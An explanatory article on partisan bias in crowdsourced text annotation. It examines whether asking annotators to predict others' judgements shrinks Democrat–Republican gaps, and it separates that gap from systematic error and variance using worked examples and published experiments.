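# Asking annotators to predict others' judgements to reduce partisan bias in text labels

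## Own judgements, predicted judgements and partisan bias

Text annotation means labelling pieces of text, for example by marking whether a comment is hateful or whether a sentence makes an argument. Developers use these labels to train and test machine learning systems, and social scientists use them to measure what people write. Researchers hire people online to produce many of the labels. Democrats and Republicans can label the same politically charged sentence differently even when they read the same instructions. One proposed remedy is to ask annotators how they think other people would label the text, either instead of or in addition to asking how they would label it themselves.

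### How people label text

*Minority Reports* (2025) describes the usual routine, in which a team first decides what a model should learn and writes guidelines for the labels. Annotators practise on trial tasks and then receive texts through an online platform. Several people label each text, and the platform merges their answers into one final label, commonly by majority vote. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) defines the majority label among three annotators as the one that at least two of them chose. If the labels are numbers on a scale, a team can average them.

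Labels cost money, so few annotators label each text. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024), which reports two experiments that put the prediction question to Democrats and Republicans, gives one to five annotators per text as the standard. A German project on hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), is a fair example of current practice. The researchers recruited eight German speakers through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and kept the six who passed a 50-item test. All six labelled a pilot set of 200 items. In the main round of 4,750 items, three people labelled each of 950 items and one person labelled each of the other 3,800, so the final label for four fifths of the items is one person's reading, with no vote to correct it.

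In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the main language processing conferences between 2018 and 2025. They grouped the tasks by purpose into building datasets, rating model output, and measuring human performance for comparison with models. Rating model output has become much more common since 2022.

Language models now label a good deal of text, and researchers check their labels against human ones. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to sort nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election into categories such as conspiracy and hate speech, then compared the results with 34 crowd workers' labels for a sample of 1,000 posts. The workers' labels varied with their ideology and party. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025),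 which presents a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators, recommends comparing the model with at least three humans, because with two there is no consensus to compare against and one person's slant weighs more. A political slant in human labels can therefore distort both the data a model learns from and the standard researchers use to judge it.

The effect of annotators' party on their labels depends on the task. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), annotators labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news, and Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans. Separate models trained on each group's labels reproduced the split. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), a politically mixed group of annotators labelled comments about COVID-19 vaccination for subject, vaccination status and regret. Party had a clear effect on the subject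 labels, but the researchers found no systematic effect on the other two.

When annotators' party affects their judgements, the final label depends on who takes the job. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where 66% of their 117 annotators were Democrats and 23% were Republicans. Three annotators drawn at random from such a pool will have a Democratic majority about 73% of the time and a Republican majority about 13% of the time. People who use the dataset later can seldom check for this. Kunilovskaya and her team coded 72 tasks by hand and found none that reported the annotators' political orientation.

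### Two questions about one sentence

An annotator's own judgement is the label they give a text after applying the instructions. Nearly every annotation project collects this kind of label. An annotator's judgement differs from their opinion on the issue, a distinction Jakobsen and colleagues draw explicitly.

An own judgement is the annotator's own answer to the labelling question. Suppose annotators rate the sentence "Cities that raised the minimum wage saw poverty fall, so Congress should raise it everywhere" on a scale from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument), and the instructions define an argument as a claim with a reason supporting it. A Republican annotator who thinks a higher minimum wage is a terrible idea can still rate the sentence 0.80, because it clearly gives a reason for its conclusion.

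The researcher then asks the same annotator what 1,000 other Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, would answer on average if they read the same instructions and sentence. The annotator says 0.60, expecting a fair number of people to let their dislike of the conclusion affect their reading. This answer is a predicted judgement, or prediction for short. Jakobsen and colleagues call it a belief.

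The 1,000 Americans are the reference population, the people whose judgements the annotator is trying to predict. The researcher has to specify this population because "other people" might mean fellow crowd workers, all American adults, or only the members of one party, and the right answer will differ between these groups. Weerasooriya and colleagues, for instance, asked annotators what people of a different political affiliation would find offensive, a procedure called vicarious annotation.

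Annotators can predict an average, as above, or a label distribution, which is the share of a population that would give each label to a text. If 70% of people would call the sentence an argument and 30% would not, those two shares are its label distribution. Chung, Song and colleagues call this the "collective answer distribution" in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*. The distribution contains information that the average loses, since an average of 0.5 can mean that everybody hesitated or that half the population answered 0 and the other half 1.

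In both formats, a prediction is correct when it matches the judgements that people in the reference population would give as their own, even if those judgements are wrong. For example, whether a comment's writer has had a vaccine is a question with a factual answer, so an annotator could predict the most popular answer perfectly and still have the wrong label.

### Where the question comes from

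Pollsters asked people to predict others' choices long before anyone labelled text for machines. Since the 1930s they have occasionally asked people who will win an election as well as whom they intend to vote for, as Rothschild and Wolfers (2012) recount in *Forecasting Elections*. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has put both questions to voters since 1952. In 2004 Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of scoring survey answers that uses what respondents expect others to say, and MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* project has applied it to subjects including chess and medical diagnosis. The idea reached crowdsourcing with Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), who had online workers think about their peers' responses in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective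 Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) had workers consider what other workers might answer, and Chung and colleagues did the same that year for the emotions in photographs of faces. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), image annotators had to consider how 100 crowd workers might respond. Work on partisan text labelling came later, from Weerasooriya and colleagues in 2023 and Jakobsen and colleagues in 2024.

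### Two quantities that both go by the name of bias

Researchers use "bias" to mean two different quantities, sometimes in the same paper, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on the other.

The partisan gap is the difference between the average (or median) labels that two parties' annotators give the same text. Jakobsen and colleagues define bias as systematic differences of this kind. The gap need not come from a mistake, since both parties' annotators may have a defensible reading of a vague instruction.

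The systematic error is the distance between the average prediction and the reference population's true average judgement. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* uses "bias" similarly, for errors that a project cannot correct by using more workers. Jakobsen and colleagues shift to a similar sense when they compare different numbers of annotators, because there they measure the distance from the population average.

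A third quantity, variance, measures how widely annotators' answers to the same text are spread. It is the average squared distance between each answer and the mean answer. High variance makes a small panel unreliable, because two or three unusual answers can shift the result a lot. Adding annotators reduces this problem because unusual answers tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct systematic error.

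The gap and the variance are also much easier to measure than the systematic error. A team that knows its annotators' parties can compute both from the labels it already has. To measure the systematic error, it needs the reference population's true average judgement, which requires a large, politically balanced sample of own judgements on the same texts. Few projects can afford such a sample, and those that can would have little need for predictions on those texts.

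### Six annotators

A small example with fictitious numbers shows how much the quantities can differ. Three Democrats and three Republicans label the minimum-wage sentence, each giving their own judgement and predicting the judgement of others. The researcher knows from a separate survey of 1,000 people, half from each party, that the true average judgement is 0.72.

| | Own judgement | Prediction |
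|---|---|---|
| Democrat 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Democrat 2 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Democrat 3 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Republican 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Republican 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Republican 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average of the Democrats | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Average of the Republicans | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Partisan gap** | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| **Variance** | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Average of all six | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| **Distance from the true average of 0.72** | 0.02 | 0.16 |

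The predictions do much better than the own judgements on the first two measures. The partisan gap almost disappears, and the variance drops by a factof about 26. But the average prediction is 0.56, well short of 0.72, while the own judgements average 0.70 despite their greater disagreement. If the project labels every sentence above 0.60 as an argument, it will label this one correctly using the own judgements but incorrectly using the predictions.

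All six annotators underestimated how readily other people would call the sentence an argument. Democrats and Republicans made nearly the same error, so comparing the parties would not reveal it. Adding sixty annotators who predict as these six do would not help either, because the average would stay at 0.56. The pattern is plausible, since Jakobsen and colleagues report that the average prediction missed the population average for some of their texts, even though predictions varied much less than annotators' own judgements.

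The predictions have one advantage in the example: they hardly depend on which annotators take part. The average own judgement would have been 0.85 with only the three Democrats and 0.55 with only the three Republicans, while the average prediction would have been 0.57 and 0.55. That stability is attractive for a team hiring from a pool that is two-thirds Democratic, although in this example the predictions stay close to the wrong value.

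Whether to ask for own judgements or predictions also depends on the number of annotators. With all six, asking for predictions is clearly worse. Taken together, the own judgements came within 0.02 of the truth, partly by luck and partly because three high Democratic answers offset two low Republican ones. With a single annotator, there are no other answers to offset the error. If one of the six is picked at random, as the TikTok project in effect did for most of its items, that person's own judgement misses the true value of 0.72 by 0.18 on average, while the prediction misses it by 0.16, so asking for the prediction is slightly better.

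## Deciding whether a labelling task calls for predictions

The researcher in the minimum-wage example wanted to know how 1,000 Americans would rate a sentence on average, so a prediction of that average was at least the right kind of label to collect. Many teams need their labels to measure something else. A team has to decide what its labels should measure before it compares annotators' own judgements with their predictions, because for some purposes even perfect predictions are the wrong thing to collect.

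### What the label should represent

Suppose someone writes "Go back where you came from" under a news story about a refugee family, and a team wants to label the comment for hatefulness. The team might want to know what share of American adults find the comment hateful, what share of refugees do, or whether it breaks a platform's written rules. The answers could be 55%, 90% and "no", and all three could be correct.

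Annotators can directly predict the share of American adults who would choose a given label. A developer might want that number to make a filter match what typical users think, and a social scientist might want it to study how audiences interpret the news. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whose truth is it anyway?* that a study of how citizens perceive political messages should measure how people actually interpret them, while a study comparing the positions of news outlets needs one consistent definition that annotators learn through specific instructions and training.

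Predictions are a poor way to judge whether a comment breaks the platform's rules. Suppose the rules ban slurs and threats but allow telling people to leave the country, and most annotators skim the rules and mark the comment as a violation. Someone who predicts those annotators' answers perfectly will reproduce their mistake. Predictions can still help if people get the rule right on average and the two parties err in opposite directions. The argument task of Jakobsen and colleagues depends on something like this. Its instructions define an argument, annotators predict how a population would apply the definition, and the population average stands in for the correct answer. A team with access to an expert should have them label a few dozen texts to check how well the average matches the correct answers.

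The simplest way to learn how refugees read the comment is to ask refugees. The general public's average rating can differ from theirs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave them 3.59. Because 85% of the participants were white and 13% were Black, the average for the two groups together is about 3.62. Even a perfect prediction of that average would understate how offensive Black participants found the posts by 0.23 points. Vicarious annotation asks for predictions about the right group, but it relies on outsiders guessing well.

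### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the team encourages annotators to give their personal views and treats the dataset as a detailed survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, the team writes one belief into its guidelines and asks all annotators to apply it. The researchers consider neither approach superior, but they warn that a team that never chooses between them will get labels that neither capture the range of views nor follow one view consistently.

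In a descriptive project, a partisan gap is a finding, because a Democrat and a Republican who disagree may both be reporting their views accurately. If the project is prescriptive, the gap is a problem the team should fix, since it suggests that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than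 chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group.

Many crowdsourcing tasks resemble the control group's, with a formal question and a sentence or two of definition. The control group tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members fell back on their personal views. A team that sets such a task may therefore be collecting personal opinions when it thinks annotators are applying a rule. If it finds a partisan gap, it should write better guidelines before it considers predictions. However, the experiment measured agreement rather than correctness, and 20 people with the same guidelines can all misread a post in the same way.

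Asking annotators to be impartial is no substitute for detailed guidelines. In *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) had 784 Americans judge whether sentences from news articles were biased, with ten people judging each sentence. They gave the annotators instructions and examples, and asked them to set aside their personal preferences. Agreement was still low (kappa = 0.21), and it was higher among people with similar politics.

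A prescriptive team can also ask annotators to record which guideline they applied to each text, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If Democrats keep citing one guideline and Republicans another, the team knows which part of the guidelines to rewrite.

No guidelines cover every case. Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators will have to use personal judgement for some texts, and point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. A team could reasonably ask for predictions on the texts its guidelines don't settle, if it is willing to let the typical reader decide. Otherwise, predictions belong in descriptive projects that need a single number or label for each text. A descriptive project meant to keep the individual answers needs annotators' own judgements.

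### Minority readings

The most serious objection to asking for predictions is that it erases minority views. Röttger and colleagues warn that reducing many labels to one, by majority vote or otherwise, risks discarding minority beliefs. Asking annotators for the majority's answer seems worse, because the minority's reading is never recorded. A Republican who finds a comment harmless but expects most people to call it hateful will label it "hateful", and later users of the dataset won't know that this person disagreed.

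Collecting only a few annotators' own judgements also erases minority readings. Capturing a representative range of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text, according to Röttger and colleagues, and most datasets have far fewer. If one person in five would call a comment hateful, three annotators drawn at random will include nobody who holds that view 51% of the time, and their majority vote will be "hateful" only 10% of the time. An unbalanced pool makes this worse. In the Mechanical Turk pilot of Weerasooriya and colleagues, 23% of annotators were Republicans, so three drawn at random would include no Republican 46% of the time.

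I​n a project that has three annotators per text and publishes only the majority label, the reply seems right to me.

 It throws the minority view away in either case, and predictions at least depend less on who happened to take the job.

The objection holds when a team keeps every label and records who gave it. Röttger and colleagues describe models that learn how individual annotators, or groups of them, label text. Such a model combines evidence across thousands of texts, so it can learn how Republicans tend to read comments even if each comment has only three labels. Asking annotators for predictions would destroy that information. The objection also holds when the minority is the group a text attacks, since its reading may be the one the team needs.

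The format of the question also matters, because an estimate that 20% of people would call a comment hateful records a minority view that is lost when annotators only name the most popular answer. Even a correct percentage doesn't show who the 20% are or why they read the comment that way.

In *Data Bias Management*, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023) argue more generally that teams should measure bias, record it and show it to users instead of removing it, because somebody has to choose any correction and so it introduces a bias of its own. This criticism applies to predictions, since a reference population of half Democrats and half Republicans is a political choice. But a team that has to train a filter still needs a label for each text. It can meet much of the objection by asking annotators for their own judgements as well as their predictions, and releasing both along with the annotators'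 parties.

### Testing for a gap with a pilot

A team that wants a population's average reading should next run a pilot to find out whether its annotators' politics affect their labels. In the pilot, Democrats and Republicans give their own judgements on the same texts, following the instructions the team plans to use.

Recruitment needs some care. For *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) recruited through Prolific because Mechanical Turk did not let them balance their groups. Sap and colleagues used a separate screening survey to find politically varied annotators, which also avoids asking about politics just before the labelling starts. The survey should ask for left–right position as well as party, since the two can lead to different conclusions.

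The team then subtracts the Democrats' average from the Republicans' average for each text. A single average across all texts can hide these gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but vulgar posts as more offensive, so a team that pooled the posts could have concluded that politics hardly affected the ratings.

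However, gaps for single texts are noisy. If five Democrats and five Republicans give yes-or-no labels to a text that splits each party evenly, the share answering yes will differ between the parties by an average of about 25 percentage points through chance alone. To allow for this, the team can shuffle the party tags among its annotators a thousand times and calculate the typical gap after each shuffle. If the real typical gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, politics probably matters.

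A statistical model gives a better estimate of the gap's size. A simple version is

label = a + b·R + t + g·R + u + e

where R is +½ for a Republican and −½ for a Democrat. The number b is the average partisan gap, and a is the average label with the parties weighted equally. The text effect t allows some texts to attract higher labels from everybody, and g is the amount by which a text's gap differs from the average gap. The annotator effect u covers a person's general tendency to give high or low labels, and e is whatever remains. For yes-or-no labels, a logistic version of the model works the same way.

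Leaving out the annotator effect makes the pilot look more precise than it is. Forty people who label 50 texts each produce 2,000 labels, but there are still only 40 people to compare. If a tenth of the variation comes from stable differences between annotators, those labels measure the partisan gap about as precisely as 340 independent ones would.

This rough guide to pilot size assumes that each person gives 50 yes-or-no labels, that annotators' rates of answering "yes" have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the remaining noise in each label has a standard deviation of 0.4. With 20 annotators from each party, the margin of error on the average gap is about 7 points. It falls to about 4.5 points with 50 from each party and about 3 points with 100.

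A partisan gap can be real but too small to be worth correcting. In Weerasooriya and colleagues' pilot, about three quarters of the partisans were Democrats. Compared with a balanced pool, that mix shifts the average label by about a quarter of the partisan gap, so a 4-point gap shifts it by 1 point and a 30-point gap by 7 or 8. With only three annotators, chance typically moves the average for a contested yes-or-no text by 20 to 30 points. A team with a 4-point gap should therefore address variance first, while a team with a 30-point gap has a reason to try predictions or to reweight its labels by party.

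### Gaps that researchers have measured

Some of the clearest early evidence of partisan bias comes from fact-checking. La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020), in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, found that people tend to trust content that matches their beliefs, even when experts have marked it as false. Ten American workers rated each of 120 statements by US politicians on scales with 6 and 100 levels, according to *Fact-Checking at Scale with Crowdsourcing*, a later summary by La Barbera, Soprano and colleagues. As Demartini and colleagues describe, Republican workers rated Republican politicians' statements as more truthful than Democratic workers did at every level of truthfulness, and Democrats favoured their own side in the same way. The gap appeared even though the experts' verdicts were easy to find. More than 70% of the sources that workers cited came from PolitiFact, the fact-checking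 site that had supplied the statements.

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, ran a larger version with 180 statements, some of them Australian, and kept the original fact-checks out of the search results. They measured how well workers told true statements from false ones, not how much workers favoured their own party. Workers' stated party made no significant difference (p = 0.315), but their political views did. Liberals scored 0.453 higher than conservatives (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.879), or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Asking workers to predict others' judgements would be a strange remedy here, because a statement's truth doesn't depend on what most people think of it.

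Toxicity ratings also show sizeable political differences. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of −0.374 between conservatism and offensiveness ratings for anti-Black posts, and of 0.171 for vulgar posts. Squared, these correlations mean that politics accounted for about 14% and 3% of the variation between participants. The researchers deliberately asked for personal perceptions and didn't define toxicity, so participants' politics could easily influence their ratings. They also averaged each person's ratings over several posts, which reduces noise and makes correlations larger than they would be for single labels. In their second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, though the first study had found little evidence of this. In that second study, political leaning no longer significantly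 predicted ratings of anti-Black posts.

Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) found a much smaller gap in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, where they asked about a text's position instead of its offensiveness. Their 398 annotators read 2,050 statements from news articles and marked whether each one agreed, disagreed or was neutral towards the view that global warming is a serious concern. Eight people labelled each statement, and the researchers fitted a model with effects for both statements and annotators. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to answer "agree", perhaps because sceptics find statements about the climate more alarmist than other readers do. Since 38% of the statements were labelled "agree", the difference was only about 2 percentage points. The effect of gender was almost as large, with women 1.04 times as likely to answer "agree".

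Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether the instructions affect the gap. They had 1,013 Americans label 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage, using four sets of guidelines adapted from earlier projects. Four people labelled each sentence under each set: a liberal man, a liberal woman, a conservative man and a conservative woman.

| Guidelines | What annotators had to find | Difference between liberals and conservatives |
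|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinionated claim | Not significant |
| 2 | A claim that supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.01 |
| 3 | A claim for or against the topic, backed by evidence or reasoning | p ≤ 0.0001 |
| 4 | Evidence that supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.001 |

Under guidelines 2 to 4, conservatives, and conservative men in particular, marked more sentences as claims or arguments. The p-values for these gaps probably overstate the evidence somewhat, because the tests treated every label as independent although each person labelled about ten sentences. Finding a significant gap under one set of guidelines but not another also doesn't prove that the two gaps differ. There was no gap under guidelines 1, but agreement between the groups was low there too.

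The four sets of guidelines differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. The design used in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) would help, because it separates the effect of a definition's meaning from that of its length. Participants rate news articles for several kinds of bias, and for each kind they receive one of three definitions at random, in either a short or a long version. A team with two drafts of its instructions could assign them at random in its pilot and keep the one with the smaller gap, as long as both drafts describe what the team wants to measure.

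The most recent large experiment found very little partisan bias. Van der Velden and colleagues recruited 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and 2,000 in the United States in 2023, and asked them what position a party took in a sentence. Some sentences stated a position clearly ("Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult"), and others were vague ("Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders"). The distance between a participant's ideology and the party's had practically no effect on whether the participant identified the position correctly. On the vague sentences, it had small effects in different directions. Under a strict definition of a position, Dutch participants far from the party were about 10 points more likely to be correct than those close to it. Under a looser definition, distant Americans were about 5 points less likely to be correct. The experiment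 covered only four issues in each country, but its results fit the 2026 study of vaccine comments, in which party clearly affected only one of the three kinds of label.

Partisan gaps therefore seem to arise only when the text or the instructions leave some room for interpretation, and many labelling tasks may leave too little for predictions to be worth collecting. The argument task that Jakobsen and colleagues used in 2024 did leave enough room, and Democrats and Republicans differed measurably in their own judgements.

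## Two experiments with Democrats and Republicans

Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether Democrats and Republicans differ less when they predict other people's judgements than when they give their own. They recruited 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read a statement and rated from 0 to 1 whether it was an argument. They then predicted the average rating others would give it, and were paid more for accurate predictions. Everyone answered both questions, so the researchers could compare the partisan gap in participants' own judgements with the gap in their predictions about the same statements.

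### Choosing the texts

The choice of task goes back to the 2022 study of argument guidelines, which had the same lead researcher. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues expected politics to matter there because people may judge an argument by how they feel about its conclusion, especially when the text is ambiguous. Annotators agreed fairly easily on sentences that clearly stated an outcome, such as what a higher minimum wage would do. They had more trouble with factual statements and political storytelling, such as a sentence predicting that "conservatives shout back that the idea is a job killer".

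The 2022 study had many sentences but too few labels on each to measure the partisan gap for any single sentence. The 2024 experiments instead used very few texts and hundreds of readers. The texts came from a collection of 78,376 online debates that Durmus and Cardie (2019) compiled for research in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*. The collection covers a ten-year period and includes detailed profiles of the participants.

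Jakobsen and colleagues narrowed 14 texts down to six and then to four. They ran a pilot with 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans and picked texts on which the two groups' own judgements differed. Some of the final texts argued for a position associated with Democrats and the others for one associated with Republicans.

A pilot of this size can reliably detect only large gaps. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 20 is about 0.19. A text with a true gap of 0.15 would show a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time, so some of the ten discarded texts may also have had sizeable gaps. A few of the 14 texts could also have looked partisan by chance, but this did little harm because the main experiments measured the gap in own judgements again with many more people.

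Picking contested texts makes sense for a first test, since predictions can only reduce a partisan gap where one exists. But it limits how far the results apply to an ordinary labelling project, where the parties will agree about many of the texts. On those texts, asking for predictions can introduce systematic error without reducing any partisan gap.

### Predicting the average of both parties

Experiment 1 had 641 Democrats and 619 Republicans. After giving their own rating, they predicted the average rating of a population that was half Democrats and half Republicans. On the Democratic-stance arguments, the gap between the parties' medians was 0.15 for participants' own judgements and 0.02 for their predictions. On the Republican-stance arguments, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.01.

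| | Position argued for | Gap in own judgements | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (641 Democrats, 619 Republicans) | Democratic | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| | Republican | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Experiment 2 (169 Democrats, 161 Republicans) | Democratic | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | Republican | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The gap that remained in Experiment 1 was statistically significant, so asking for predictions did not completely remove the partisan difference. But with more than 600 people on each side, even a very small difference can be significant. In a pool as unbalanced as the one Weerasooriya and colleagues recruited, a gap of 0.02 would move the average label by only about 0.005.

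A small partisan gap doesn't show that the predictions are useful labels. If every annotator answered 0.5 to every text, the gap would be zero but the labels would be useless. To rule this out, a researcher would check whether texts with high true averages also receive high predictions. Four texts are too few for that check, because the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

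### Predicting each party separately

Experiment 2 was smaller, with 169 Democrats and 161 Republicans. Participants separately predicted the average rating among Democrats and among Republicans.

Their predictions for the two parties moved apart, which is some evidence that participants were not just giving answers closer to the middle of the scale. This is also compatible with the small partisan gaps in the table. Suppose Democratic and Republican annotators both predict that Democrats will rate a statement 0.65 and that Republicans will rate it 0.50. The predictions for the two parties are 0.15 apart, but the partisan gap is zero because annotators from both parties made the same predictions.

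The gap between Democratic and Republican participants fell from 0.05 to 0.01 on Democratic-stance arguments and from 0.10 to 0.01 on Republican-stance ones. The gaps also shrank in Experiment 1, but the groups here are smaller, so the margin of error is about twice as wide. The drop from 0.05 is the weakest of the four results because the gap was small to begin with.

The researchers were surprised that Republicans' predictions for Democratic-stance arguments were lower than their own judgements. A Republican correcting for partisanship should predict an average above their own rating, because Democrats rate these arguments more highly. If Democrats' predictions also fall below their own judgements, and by more, the gap between the parties still narrows, but they converge on a number that is too low.

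### The predictions were too low

For some texts, the average prediction was close to 0.57 while the true average was about 0.67. The labels were therefore off by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the partisan gap had almost disappeared.

A little algebra shows how both can happen at once. Let ΔD be the Democrats' average prediction minus their average own judgement, and ΔR the same difference for Republicans. If the reference population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and the participants are typical of their parties, then

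systematic error = (ΔD + ΔR) / 2

change in the partisan gap = ΔD − ΔR

where the gap is the Democrats' average minus the Republicans'. Suppose the gap on a Democratic-stance argument falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the average prediction is 0.10 too low. Democrats must then have moved down by 0.12 and Republicans by 0.08. If Democrats had moved down by 0.02 and Republicans up by 0.02, the gap would have shrunk by exactly the same amount with no systematic error at all.

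An error of 0.10 is large compared with the bias that the predictions are supposed to remove. Take a text with a gap of 0.15 in own judgements. A large panel consisting entirely of Democrats would miss the balanced average by half the gap, or 0.075. If the predictions for that text are 0.10 too low, the team would do better to average the own judgements of a panel with no Republicans in it. (This treats the gap between medians as if it were a gap between averages, so the comparison is approximate.)

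That comparison holds only for large panels. With two or three annotators per text, the less variable predictions may still come out ahead.

### What the design leaves open

Participants always gave their own judgement before their prediction. Jakobsen and colleagues therefore did not test asking only for predictions, which a project might do to save money.

The question order could widen or narrow the gap in predictions. People who have just answered 0.9 may stay close to that number when they predict, which would widen the gap. Or they may take a second question about the same statement as a hint that the two answers should differ, which could narrow the gap and might also push high ratings down. Randomly assigning some annotators to give only predictions would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out. If predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 250 people per group would give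 an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 on a single text. Until someone runs that test, a team that wants to rely on these results should ask both questions in the original order.

Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that annotators' predictions could help AI systems generalise better and reduce harm to underrepresented groups, but they did not train a model, and four texts would have been far too few to train one. They call for further studies of other tasks and of downstream applications.

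In the 2022 study, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model then common in text classification, on about 17,000 labelled sentences from an existing dataset. They then compared its output with the labels that the study's four groups of annotators had given to its 600 sentences. The model did worst, or joint worst, on the labels of conservative men under all four sets of guidelines. However, the best and worst groups differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the arguments and raises fewer false alarms. If other tasks are similar, closing the partisan gap in the training labels may change a model's measured performance only slightly.

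A direct test would need hundreds or thousands of texts. Researchers would train one model on annotators' own judgements and another on their predictions of others' judgements, at the same cost, then compare both models with a large, politically balanced set of annotators' own judgements on new texts. The balanced set is essential because if each model were tested on the kind of labels it was trained on, the predictions could look better merely because they vary less.

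### Open data and later evidence

The data and code are available on GitHub and the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials. Because the same people gave their own judgements and predicted others', other researchers can recalculate the gaps, see how individual participants' answers shifted, and draw small panels at random to test how accurate they would have been. They cannot use the data to tell what people would have predicted if they had not given their own judgement first.

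The paper came out as a preprint in October 2024, and the published version was still forthcoming in 2026. There seems to be no direct replication. The closest later evidence comes from *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which studied gender and toxicity instead of political party and arguments. It used an earlier dataset of 120 online comments. At least 50 American crowd workers from the relevant gender group had said whether they personally found each comment toxic, and other people had estimated what percentage of that group would. The team also collected both kinds of answer from 97 non-binary participants.

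This dataset has the prediction-only group that the party experiments lack, because the people who made predictions had not also given their own judgements. They still systematically underestimated the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. Averaging more predictions improved accuracy quickly at first but soon stopped helping. The underestimation in the party experiments is therefore probably not just a result of asking for own judgements first, although this evidence is indirect because the task and groups were different. Amin and colleagues did not compare Democrats with Republicans, so the finding that predictions shrink the partisan gap still depends on the four texts that Jakobsen and colleagues chose.

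## Why predictions differ less between parties than judgements do

Democrats and Republicans could make similar predictions because they know how other people read a text and take that into account, or because nobody knows much about other readers and everyone gives a cautious answer near the middle of the scale. Either would produce the small partisan gaps that Jakobsen and colleagues measured, but cautious answers make poor labels. A simple model helps estimate how much each explanation contributed.

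### Weighing one's own judgement against a guess

Suppose each annotator starts with a guess, s, about how people in general would rate a text, and then moves it some of the way towards their own judgement, j. Their prediction is

prediction = (1 − w)·s + w·j + noise

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. An annotator with w = 0 ignores their own reading, and one with w = 1 assumes that everybody reads the text as they do. If a Republican rates the minimum-wage sentence 0.80, guesses 0.50 for people in general and has a w of 0.3, they will predict about 0.59.

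Averaging over many annotators removes the noise. Subtracting the Republicans' average from the Democrats' then gives

gap in predictions = (1 − w)·(Democrats' s − Republicans' s) + w·(gap in own judgements)

If both parties start from the same guess, however inaccurate, the first term is zero and the partisan gap shrinks to w times its original size.

The average ratings from Experiment 1 give an estimate of w. (The gaps are slightly different from those in the previous section, which were between medians.)

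| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic-stance arguments: own judgement | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Democratic-stance arguments: prediction | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Republican-stance arguments: own judgement | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Republican-stance arguments: prediction | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
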